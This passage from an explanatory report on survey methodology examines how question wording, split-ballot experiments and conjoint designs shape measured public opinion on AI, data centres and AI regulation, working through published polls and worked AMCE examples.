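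In Echelon Insights' June survey, the order of two options changed when second choices were counted. The state of democracy led jobs and the economy by 13% to 10% on first choices. More people chose jobs second (13%, compared with 9%), so jobs led by 23% to 22% when both choices were combined. Both leads are small enough to be chance in a sample of 1,012, but the reversal comes only from how the same answers were counted.

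## Experiments on question wording

In the first three months of 2026, four pollsters asked Americans whether they would oppose a data centre near them. Opposition was 28% in a Public First poll for Politico, reported by E&E News; 49% in a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center; 65% in the Quinnipiac University Poll; and 71% in a Gallup poll, published in Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*.

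| Poll | Question | Oppose | Neither, unsure or no answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, 16–19 January | Support or oppose a new data centre within three miles of home (paraphrased) | 28% | 36% | 37% |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | "would you (oppose) or (support) the construction of new data centers in your area?" | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| Gallup, 2–18 March | Favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | 71% | About 2% | 27% |
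| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | "support or oppose the building of an AI data center in your community" | 65% | 11% | 24% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac mentioned AI in the question, but Annenberg did not. Politico and Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, while the other two offered only support or oppose. The polls also differed in interview method and in the questions that came first, which the table doesn't show. Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone and asked this question after more than 20 others about AI, including some on job losses and fake videos. Annenberg surveyed people online and asked it just after questions about AI's effect on their utility costs and whether government had done enough to regulate AI.

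The middle answer can't fully explain the difference between the Politico and Quinnipiac polls. It draws people away from both sides, so removing it can't lower support or opposition. Without it, opposition in Politico's poll could have reached 64%, close to Quinnipiac's figure, but support would have been at least 37%, and Quinnipiac found 24%.

The middle answer could fully explain the difference between the Annenberg and Quinnipiac results. Among people who took a side, opponents were 70% in Annenberg's poll (49 ÷ 70), 73% in Quinnipiac's (65 ÷ 89) and 72% in Gallup's (71 ÷ 98). This explanation assumes that people in the middle would have split like those who took a side. In Politico's poll, opponents were only 43% of those who took a side (28 ÷ 65).

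Poll timing accounts for part of Politico's low figure. When Politico repeated its question in the summer, 41% were opposed and 24% in support, according to Lake Oconee News' *Tocher* (2026). Annenberg also repeated its question, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports 61% opposed and 14% in support. Among those who took a side, 63% were then opposed in Politico's poll and 81% in Annenberg's. An 18-point gap remained, down from 27, so the two months between the winter polls cannot be the only cause.

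The remaining 18 points could come from who joins each panel, from the phrase "within three miles", or from Politico's other questions. Politico also asked respondents about a new power plant, road, warehouse and shopping mall near their homes, and a data centre may seem fairly ordinary alongside these. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

Such gaps are common. E&E News' *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* reports a survey by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned firm, in which 32% opposed a data centre in their community. At about the same time, in December 2025, Change Research found 52% opposed. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed in September 2026, while Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put the figure at 57% of voters in late November. The difference between those last two polls may reflect whom the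 firms asked and how, rather than a sharp fall in opposition over two months.

### How a split ballot works

A pollster can remove most of these doubts by varying only the wording. In a split-ballot experiment, a computer randomly assigns each respondent to one version of a question, so the groups have roughly the same mix of ages, parties and temperaments. The same firm interviews every group in the same week and asks the same earlier questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the cause.

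Split-sample wording experiments need large samples because each version of the question goes to only some of the respondents. For answers near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two versions, each with *n* respondents, is about 1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*). A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of about ±3 points, but the difference between two halves of that survey has a margin of about ±6. Detecting a five-point effect takes about 770 people per version.

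Random assignment also helps with opt-in panels. The usual margin of error doesn't apply to volunteers, but a pollster can calculate how much two randomly formed groups of them are likely to differ by chance. An experiment on volunteers can therefore reliably show that wording affects answers, although the effect may be larger or smaller in the general public.

### A pause with and without arguments

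In April 2023, YouGov used a split ballot to check one of its own results. It had found that 69% of adults supported a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems, which more than 1,000 technology leaders had just called for in an open letter. Critics suspected that the question was loaded because it quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" and gave no opposing view. YouGov then gave each of 1,000 US citizens one of three versions of the question.

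| Version | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its warning (the original wording) | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, its warning and a reply from critics | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect, and the test is too small to support a much stronger conclusion. With about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between any two versions is about ±7.5 points, so the letter could have raised support by several points or not at all. The critics' reply that a pause would threaten "enormous social and economic benefits" may also have had little effect because most people had no firm view of AI research for it to change.

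The same experiment shows why comparisons between polls are risky. The original wording produced 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second, although YouGov ran both in the same month. That eight-point gap is too large to be chance, and it is twice the biggest difference between the three wordings. For the second poll, YouGov had changed the preceding questions and surveyed citizens instead of all adults, and slightly more time had passed since the news of the letter.

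### Naming a cause

The April 2023 survey also contains evidence of a much larger effect. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It later asked about nine possible causes. 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so.

Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race ought to be concerned that the human race will end. But 66% of respondents were concerned about the first and only 43% about the second, so at least 23% were concerned about the specific danger but not the general one. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The survey did not use random assignment here, but the conclusion doesn't require it because the same people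 answered both questions.

The excess for AI is only three points, which chance could explain. Still, the pattern matters for any poll that lists harms, because a named harm brings a picture to mind and people react to the picture. Similarly, more of Blue Rose Research's respondents feared losing a job in the family to AI than feared losing one for any reason. A legislator who compares general concern about AI with concern about, say, deepfakes should expect the second figure to be somewhat higher, even if people did not have deepfakes in mind when they answered the general question.

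### Naming AI, costs and benefits

Quinnipiac's phrase "AI data center" looks loaded, since a person who dislikes AI might oppose the building for that reason alone. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tested this with two descriptions of data centres in a survey of 2,702 registered voters. One described them as powering technologies such as AI, and the other as places that store information and process data.

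Mentioning AI in the question made little difference. Opposition to building data centres across the country was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't. If half the sample saw each version, the margin of error on that difference is nearly ±4 points, so the effect is probably small and may be zero. Opposition to data centres in the respondent's own community was about 65% with either wording.

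The proposed data centre's distance from respondents mattered far more. About 53% opposed construction nationally, 65% in their own community and 73% to 74% on property near their home. The phrases "in your area", "in your community" and "within three miles" may therefore not be interchangeable, although none of the polls compared here tested them against each other.

Opposition to data centres thus seems to be largely separate from people's views of AI. The Annenberg results also suggest this, since opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between spring and summer while expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons but read out only three (electricity costs, water use and noise), so an opponent who simply wanted less AI could say so only by declining the list.

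Politico tested the effect of mentioning both Trump and AI. Half of its respondents supported more data centres across the United States when the question was neutral. When the question described a push by President Trump to develop AI by building them, support fell from 49% to 28% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, and from 36% to 15% among undecided voters. Since mentioning AI alone moved support by only two points in the Change Research test, Trump's name probably caused most of the drop. E&E News does not say whether different people answered the two versions, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

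Answers appear to shift most when a question spells out drawbacks or benefits. In January 2025, for its *National Survey Results* (2025), Public Policy Polling told 708 registered voters that data centres take up large amounts of land and water and typically produce noise and water pollution. It then asked about clearing the way for "Big Tech companies to construct massive data centers", which 16% supported and 58% opposed. Two months later, Change Research asked registered voters about building data centres across the country, and 65% were in support and 14% opposed.

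Napolitan News Service (2026) described data centres to 1,000 registered voters in May 2026 as the facilities behind the high-speed internet people use for remote work, education, telehealth and streaming. It found 49% in favour of a data centre in their community and 40% opposed. A month earlier, Change Research had found about 25% in favour and 65% opposed.

| Question | Support | Oppose | Nearest Change Research result |
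|---|---|---|---|
| Costs listed (Public Policy Polling, January 2025) | 16% | 58% | 65% support, 14% oppose (March 2025, national) |
| Benefits listed (Napolitan News Service, May 2026) | 49% | 40% | 25–26% support, 65% oppose (April 2026, local) |

Both comparisons are between different firms, so they have the same weaknesses as the data-centre figures above. Navigator and Change Research differed by 20 points on opposition in December without any obviously loaded wording, so Napolitan's gap of 25 points is only slightly larger than ordinary differences between firms can produce. The gap of 44 points between Public Policy Polling and Change Research is more than twice that 20-point difference. Two months of news are unlikely to explain it, and most of it is probably due to wording. But the loaded question combined land, water, noise, pollution, "Big Tech" and an executive order from President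 Biden, so it is impossible to tell which of these raised opposition. Someone might oppose the plan because they dislike technology companies, without thinking about water.

### Human-like descriptions of AI

Other experiments keep the questions the same and vary what people read beforehand. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the common criticism that writers mislead the public by describing AI as if it were a person. Participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. For each topic, half of them got a version with human-like language. In the human-like version of one passage, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version refers to "the mechanisms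 behind them".

The study measured worries about AI separately. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors, teachers and other workers, who is responsible when it causes harm, how far testing can make it safe, and whether its effect on society is positive. For each outcome, the researchers subtracted the average change among people who read the plain version from the average change among people who read the human-like one. This removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as people giving more thoughtful answers the second time they were asked.

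Among the 718 people in these four groups, human-like language had little effect on any of the outcomes. Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data are five times as probable if there is no effect as if there is one. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other.

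The result is less firm for the case that matters most to safety debates. Among readers of the articles about language models, the outcome for loss of control was inconclusive, so describing chatbots as "thinking" might still make people somewhat more afraid of losing control of them. The researchers also excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 19% of those who read the plain text about language models but 12.5% of those who read the text describing them in human terms. If the plain text was harder to follow, the two remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

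A fifth group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative, and they became less confident in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the evidence on loss of control was again inconclusive.

This part of the study has a weaker design because Hou and colleagues compared the group only with itself. They also asked different questions about loss of control and safety testing before and after, in the same order for everyone, so confidence in testing might have fallen simply because the second set described harder cases. The questions on work and on society were the same both times, which makes those two results more trustworthy. They suggest that a frightening text can worsen a person's overall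 view of AI without changing her expectations about jobs. After reading pages of warnings, some participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI often argue that the warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. If so, a rise in concern about loss of control would reduce concern about other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through the online platform Prolific.

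Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophe, present harms or benefits from AI. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, judging whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

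| Study | Date | Participants | Effect of catastrophe headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 (scale of 1 to 5) |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42, likelihood up 0.36 (scales of 1 to 10) |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability up 0.12 (scale of 1 to 5); impact up 0.11, likelihood up 0.07 (scales of 1 to 10) |

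As intended, the headlines raised the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Most ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, whereas they would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which is the best evidence for distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at a 5% threshold three or four of those would appear significant by chance alone (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After they corrected for the number of tests, the fall just missed the threshold (*P* = 0.051). In Study 3, which had about 1,200 people per group instead of 750, the fall disappeared. Chance is therefore the most likely explanation, although Study 3 had no British participants and can't rule out an effect among them.

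The rise in the other ratings fits the idea that alarming news about one danger makes people a little more worried about AI as a whole. In Study 1, headlines about catastrophe raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18, about two-thirds of the 0.28 rise in the rating for catastrophes. In Study 3 the ratio was about half, though after the correction that smaller effect could be due to chance.

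These results refute a strong version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes other harms seem less real. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because the critics are mostly concerned with limited attention, money and legislators' time, and ratings don't make people choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank risks in the first two studies, but based their conclusion on the ratings. A MaxDiff exercise after the headlines would be a harder test of that conclusion.

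Hoes and Gilardi also write that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks, but their study measured beliefs about capability, likelihood and impact, not worry. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes and about equal in impact. They gave these ratings in the first half of 2024, long before the reports of rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's question on human survival.

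Campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from tests of campaign messages, that warnings about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because a message about extinction can raise worry about extinction without changing other worries and still persuade few people to act.

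### Which changes matter

| Change | Effect on answers | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listing costs before the question | Support for data centres 49 points lower | Two firms, two months apart |
| Naming a cause of extinction | Concern up to 23 points higher | Same people, one survey |
| Offering a middle answer | Could explain a 16-point gap in opposition | Two firms, same season |
| Adding Trump and AI | Support about 21 points lower among Harris voters | One survey, assignment unclear |
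| Adding AI alone | National opposition 4 points higher, local about the same | Two versions, one survey |
| Adding arguments about a pause | Support within 4 points | Random assignment |
| Describing AI in human-like terms | Little or none | Random assignment |
| Showing headlines about catastrophe | Belief in AI's capability for catastrophe about 0.3 points higher out of 5; immediate harms not consistently lower | Random assignment |

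The large effects come almost entirely from comparisons without random assignment, while the randomised tests found small ones. Loaded lists, named causes and middle answers very probably do change responses, since the gaps are large and it is clear how each would work. But the exact figures are unreliable, and part of the contrast arises because researchers have mostly randomised mild changes in wording. None of these studies randomly gave half its sample a question mentioning land, water and noise and the other half a neutral question. The effect of a middle answer would be just as easy to test, and a split ballot could also show whether the phrase "products and services" explains why Ipsos gets more positive answers about AI than Pew does.

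A pollster could use the same method to measure concern about specific harms. The pollster would ask six random groups how concerned they are about AI, in identical words except that five versions end by naming a harm (jobs, children's safety, electricity bills, misinformation or loss of control) and the sixth names none. About 770 people per group, or 4,620 in all, would give a margin of ±5 points on the difference between any two groups. Each person would rate at most one harm, so rating one couldn't affect how they rate the next. Comparing the other groups with the sixth would show how much naming a harm adds to concern.

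## Conjoint experiments and priced trade-offs

A split ballot compares versions of a question that differ in one respect, so a pollster who wants to test several harms at several degrees of severity soon needs thousands of people. A conjoint experiment varies many things at once. Respondents repeatedly choose between two options, such as AI policies with different effects on jobs and prices. An option that is better in one respect is often worse in another, so the choices show what people would give up, which a rating of concern does not.

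### From choices to an AMCE

Suppose a pollster wants to know how people weigh job losses, household bills and accidents when they judge AI policies. She chooses which features to describe and which levels each can take. Each policy eliminates 1% or 5% of the country's jobs, leaves the monthly electricity bill unchanged or adds $20 to it, and carries a 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 yearly risk of a serious AI accident. A computer then builds each policy by drawing one level of each feature at random.

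Drawing the levels at random separates the effects of features that occur together in real life. A policy that lets companies build AI faster might eliminate jobs and raise bills at the same time, and nobody could tell which effect people disliked. When a computer draws the levels, policies with 5% job losses have, on average, the same bills and accident risks as policies with 1% job losses. If people choose the 5% policies less often, the reason must be the job losses.

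Each of the table's eight rows is an invented choice between two policies. Each policy combines a level of job losses, a monthly bill and an accident risk.

| Pair | Chosen policy | Rejected policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1%, no rise, 1 in 1,000 | 5%, +$20, 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1%, +$20, 1 in 1,000 | 5%, no rise, 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 5%, no rise, 1 in 1,000 | 1%, +$20, 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 1%, no rise, 1 in 1,000 | 5%, no rise, 1 in 100 |
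| 5 | 1%, +$20, 1 in 1,000 | 5%, +$20, 1 in 100 |
| 6 | 5%, no rise, 1 in 1,000 | 5%, +$20, 1 in 100 |
| 7 | 1%, no rise, 1 in 100 | 5%, +$20, 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 | 1%, +$20, 1 in 1,000 | 1%, no rise, 1 in 100 |

The usual summary of such data is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one of its features changes from one level to another. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced it in 2014 in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, with applications to voting and to attitudes towards immigrants. Under the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), researchers can estimate it by subtracting the rate at which people chose options with the old level from the rate at which they chose options with the new one.

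Eight of the 16 policies in the table involve 5% job losses, and people chose two of them. The other eight involve 1% job losses, and people chose six. The AMCE of the higher job losses is therefore 25% − 75% = −50 percentage points.

| Change in the policy | Chosen at the worse level | Chosen at the better level | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost: 1% to 5% | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | −50 points |
| Monthly bill: no rise to +$20 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | −25 points |
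| Accident risk: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | −75 points |

An AMCE is smaller than the gap people would expect from a direct contest. In the six of eight pairs where the bills differed, people chose the cheaper policy four times and the more expensive one twice, a gap of 33 points. The AMCE is only 25 points because it also counts pairs 4 and 5, where both policies had the same bill, so the bill could not affect the choice.

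A real study needs thousands of choices, but each choice provides information about every feature, so the researcher doesn't have to divide the sample among the features.

### Safety, innovation and who makes the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. The experiment varied three features of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation in AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading about the possible benefits and risks in that area.

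Across all the countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They also preferred governments over firms and international over national rules, but these effects were about a quarter as large. Both proposals in a pair had the same purpose about 43% of the time. When the purposes differed, the 12-point effect means that people chose safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%, a gap of 12 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 21 points.

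| Country | Purpose people preferred | Who should develop the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but chance could explain it | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, by a modest margin | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
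| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The preference for safety is the most reliable result. It was about equally strong for workplaces, policing and warfare, and it didn't change significantly as people worked through the survey. Compared with the first set of questions, the preference for government rules was 4 points stronger in the second set and 3 points stronger in the third. If it averaged about 3 points over the three sets, it was less than 1 point in the first, so some respondents may have formed it while taking the survey.

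Lundgren and Tallberg recruited volunteers from online panels, and 39% of them failed a demanding attention check. The results were similar, and if anything slightly stronger, among those who passed. Respondents chose the first proposal 56% of the time, but this doesn't bias the AMCEs because each level was equally likely to appear in either position.

The experiment also shows why it helps to collect choices as well as ratings. Respondents chose between proposals and also rated each one from 1 to 7, and those in China rated all the proposals higher than those elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to a different way of using the scale, which can't affect a choice between two proposals.

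The choices are less informative about which harms people had in mind. "People's safety against AI harms" could mean safety from surveillance, weapons or a sudden loss of income. The effect was about the same in all three areas, although AI threatens quite different things in each, so many respondents may have been reacting to the general idea of safety. General worry also affected the choices, since people who saw AI as a risk to society preferred safety more strongly than people who saw it as an opportunity.

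Lundgren and Tallberg also compared respondents who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with those who had none of the three. The first group's preference for safety was about 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government rules was about 8.6 points stronger. Legislators and senior officials mostly belong to the first group.

### Weighing harms against each other

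*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) came closer to comparing specific harms. In 2019, 932 volunteers in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India each saw five pairs of algorithms and said which one in each pair should be prohibited. The algorithms varied in seven features, including the risk that people like the respondent would lose their jobs, the number of new jobs, the treatment of personal data, and discrimination. The table shows how many percentage points some of these features added to or subtracted from the chance that people chose to prohibit an algorithm. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

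| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

The effect on employment was fairly similar across countries, while reactions to data collection and discrimination differed much more. India's unemployment figure is for a "somewhat high" risk.

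Ehret also estimated how people would judge whole combinations of features. One combination described an AI system that created jobs and put nobody at risk of unemployment, but took data without consent, discriminated, and worked in a way nobody could understand. Despite the economic gains, German respondents were more likely than average to prohibit it, and British respondents probably were too.

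The ranking of harms within each country is uncertain. With about 186 people per country, the margin of error is roughly ±6 points for each effect and about ±9 for the difference between two effects. In Germany, the 7-point lead of data collection over unemployment is within that range. Respondents also had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, so we can't tell from the results whether they wanted to prohibit either. The survey was conducted before ChatGPT's release, and the Indian sample was young, mostly male and highly educated.

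Ehret's study leaves out bills, misinformation, children's safety and loss of control. No published conjoint experiment appears to set those harms and job losses against one another, so there is no direct estimate of how much of one the public would accept to avoid another.

### What an AMCE hides

An AMCE averages over people as well as over options. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that it can therefore point in the opposite direction from what most people want. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example of five voters. Three prefer male candidates in either party, but the AMCE for male candidates is −1/15 because the other two voters care much more about a candidate's gender.

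The same thing could happen with AI policies. Suppose a policy either bans companion chatbots for under-16s or doesn't, and either adds $10 a month to household bills or adds nothing. Three people without children care mainly about their bills and would slightly prefer no ban. Two parents care mainly about the ban. The two groups would rank the four policies as follows.

| Rank | Three people without children | Two parents |
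|---|---|---|
| 1 | No ban, no rise | Ban, no rise |
| 2 | Ban, no rise | Ban, +$10 |
| 3 | No ban, +$10 | No ban, no rise |
| 4 | Ban, +$10 | No ban, +$10 |

Four policies make six pairs, and each policy appears in three of them. If everyone judges all six pairs, each person sees a policy with a ban six times. Each of the three people without children chooses such a policy twice, and each of the two parents does so five times, so policies with a ban are chosen 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 16 of the 30 times they appear. Policies without a ban are chosen 14 of the 30 times they appear. The AMCE of the ban is 16/30 − 14/30 = 1/15, or about +7 percentage points.

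A pollster could therefore report that a ban makes an AI policy more popular, even though the ban would lose by three votes to two if the five people voted on it alone. The parents' strong preference outweighs the larger group's mild one because the parents choose the ban even when it comes with a higher bill, while the others oppose it only when the bills don't decide their choice.

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that the AMCE measures an average difference in vote share, which was its original interpretation. In the example, policies with a ban win an average of 53% of the votes against the other policies, and those without one win 47%. A party would gain votes by including the ban in its package of measures, at least if its opponents' packages resemble the ones in the experiment.

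The reply also explains why strength of preference should count. Nearly everyone might prefer an AI regulator with a short name to one with a long name, all else being equal, but almost nobody would accept a higher bill to get it. Counting how many people prefer each version would make the name look like the most important feature of the policy, while its AMCE would be close to zero.

Imai points out that the two sides agree about what the AMCE is but disagree about when it is the right measure. The effect on vote share is useful to a legislator drafting a package of AI laws, but much less useful to someone who wants to know how many people put children's safety before bills. *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) argues more generally that AMCEs mix people's preferences with effects of how the researcher put the options together, and proposes a different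 measure for describing preferences.

Given this objection, Lundgren and Tallberg's main result is compatible with many different mixes of preferences. When two proposals had different purposes, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. Someone who cares mostly about purpose would choose the proposal with their preferred purpose every time. Someone who cares mostly about the other two features would choose it 62.5% of the time, because those features are the same in a quarter of such pairs and favor each proposal equally often in the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5).

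As few as 37% of people could prefer safety and still produce this result, if they all care a great deal about it and everyone who prefers innovation cares only a little (0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.375 ≈ 0.61). The share preferring safety could be as high as 97% if only those who prefer innovation feel strongly (0.97 × 0.625 ≈ 0.61). Both cases are extreme and assume that people answer consistently. A majority for safety is more likely than not, but the AMCE alone does not establish it. Abramson and colleagues give a method for calculating these limits, which researchers could report next to each AMCE.

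### Five per cent of jobs or a 1% chance of catastrophe

A harm's apparent weight also depends on which levels the researcher compares. Suppose each additional 1% of jobs lost makes people 2 percentage points less likely to choose a policy, and each additional 1% chance of an AI catastrophe makes them 10 percentage points less likely. Researchers who survey these same people using different levels could find different apparent weights for the two harms.

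| Levels in the experiment | AMCE of job losses | AMCE of catastrophe | Harm with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost: 0% or 5%; catastrophe: 0% or 1% | −10 | −10 | Equal |
| Jobs lost: 0% or 10%; catastrophe: 0% or 1% | −20 | −10 | Job losses |
| Jobs lost: 0% or 5%; catastrophe: 0% or 2% | −10 | −20 | Catastrophe |

A claim that one harm "matters more" than another is incomplete unless it says how much of each harm people were comparing. If two researchers ask about different amounts, one could report that the public cares twice as much about jobs as about catastrophe and the other could report the reverse, even though people's preferences are the same.

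No rule determines which levels make a fair comparison. In a country with 100 million jobs, a 5% loss means five million people certainly lose their jobs. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening will most probably harm nobody, but if it would kill ten million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. A researcher could match the harms by the number of people affected, by the range that experts think plausible, or by what a proposed law could realistically change. Each method would give different levels and possibly a different ranking of the harms.

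People may also not respond to probabilities in proportion. Some might treat 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as equally unlikely, which would make the AMCE of the extra risk close to zero even if catastrophe terrifies them. Others might reject any policy that mentions a catastrophe, whatever its probability. A researcher can check by including at least three levels of risk and seeing whether the AMCE grows with the risk.

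Ehret's results have the same limitation. The 22 points for data collection in Germany and the 15 points for unemployment depend on how bad the worst level of each feature was. A milder privacy violation, or a description of mass unemployment, could have reversed the order.

The levels of one feature can also change the AMCE of another, so a very unlikely or extreme level can make ordinary harms look unimportant. Suppose half of all pairs include one policy with a 50% chance of catastrophe and one with none. Everyone would choose the second policy, however many jobs it cost, so job losses could affect choices only in the other half. An AMCE of −20 points for job losses would shrink to −10. Imai warns researchers against giving every level the same probability without a justification, partly because AMCEs can depend on which options people see.

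### Putting a price on a harm

Harms can be compared by expressing them in the same unit, such as dollars. In the first example, adding $20 to the monthly bill lowered the chance of choosing a policy by 25 percentage points, or 1.25 points per dollar. The extra job losses lowered it by 50 points, equivalent to a bill increase of 50 ÷ 1.25 = $40 a month, and the extra accident risk was equivalent to $60 a month. Economists call these figures willingness to pay. They are easier to interpret than AMCEs, but they still depend on the levels tested and assume that each additional dollar matters as much as the last.

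Conjoint experiments can measure trade-offs in units other than money, such as mistakes. *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (Gibbons, 2025) planned a conjoint experiment with 2,211 British adults about programs that help social workers judge which children are at risk of abuse or neglect. Respondents learn that social workers alone make the right decision about 80 of every 100 children referred to them, miss 10 who are at risk, and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. They then choose between programs that reduce each type of mistake by 0 to 10 children.

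The programs also differ in how openly they work and in whether they make a preliminary decision or only a recommendation. Gibbons can therefore estimate how many more at-risk children people would allow a program to miss in return for information that the public can understand. To test whether people choose consistently, the trial repeats the first pair at the end with the two programs' positions swapped. With six different pairs per person, Gibbons expected to detect average marginal component effects (AMCEs) of 3 to 4 points, and estimated that detecting 2 points would take 4,904 people. The trial's registration gives no results.

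Pollsters more often ask simpler questions that attach one cost to one proposal. In Politico's winter poll, 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Draeger reports that support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

| Rise in the monthly bill | Support for a local data centre | Loss of support per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
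| No rise mentioned | 37% | |
| $5 | 23% | 2.8 points |
| $50 | 12% | 0.2 points |

The first $5 a month reduced support for the data centre more than the next $45 did. A straight-line extrapolation from the drop at $5 would have predicted no support above about $13, but 12% were still in favour at $50. Some supporters may have been only mildly in favour to begin with, and others may have objected to paying anything for a technology company's electricity, even if they could easily afford $5.

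These answers are better evidence of worry about bills than most polls on data centres, because the price is the main thing that changes between the questions. About two-thirds of the original supporters had withdrawn their support when the cost reached $50 (25 ÷ 37 ≈ 68%). Presumably they had no decisive objection to AI, noise or water use, since they supported the data centre until the bill went up. Draeger doesn't say whether the same people answered all three questions. If they did, some may have lowered their support because they took the rising prices as a cue to do so.

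The question measures only what people would pay to have a data centre nearby, so the answers can't be used to price other harms. A person who refuses to pay $5 for that might gladly pay $5 a month to make AI safer or to protect jobs.

Change Research asked voters to weigh stricter AI rules against a national advantage instead of a household bill. Most registered voters in its April 2026 survey, which also tested descriptions of data centres, preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports this result without giving the percentage. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, although they were less favourable than Democrats and independents. A March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters found a similar result when the trade-off was American companies becoming less competitive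 globally.

In that earlier survey, most voters also supported keeping America's lead in AI and slowing China's development. A legislator who saw only those answers, or only the support for regulation, would not know that voters wanted both. The forced choice shows that most voters put regulation first when the two goals conflict.

The China question is less demanding than it appears, because the drawback is only a possibility. A voter who doubts that stricter rules would slow American companies can choose the rules without giving up anything. Voters also don't learn how far behind the country would fall or which harms the rules would prevent. Someone worried about chatbots that harm teenagers and someone worried about rogue AI agents can both choose stricter rules, even though addressing their concerns would take different laws.

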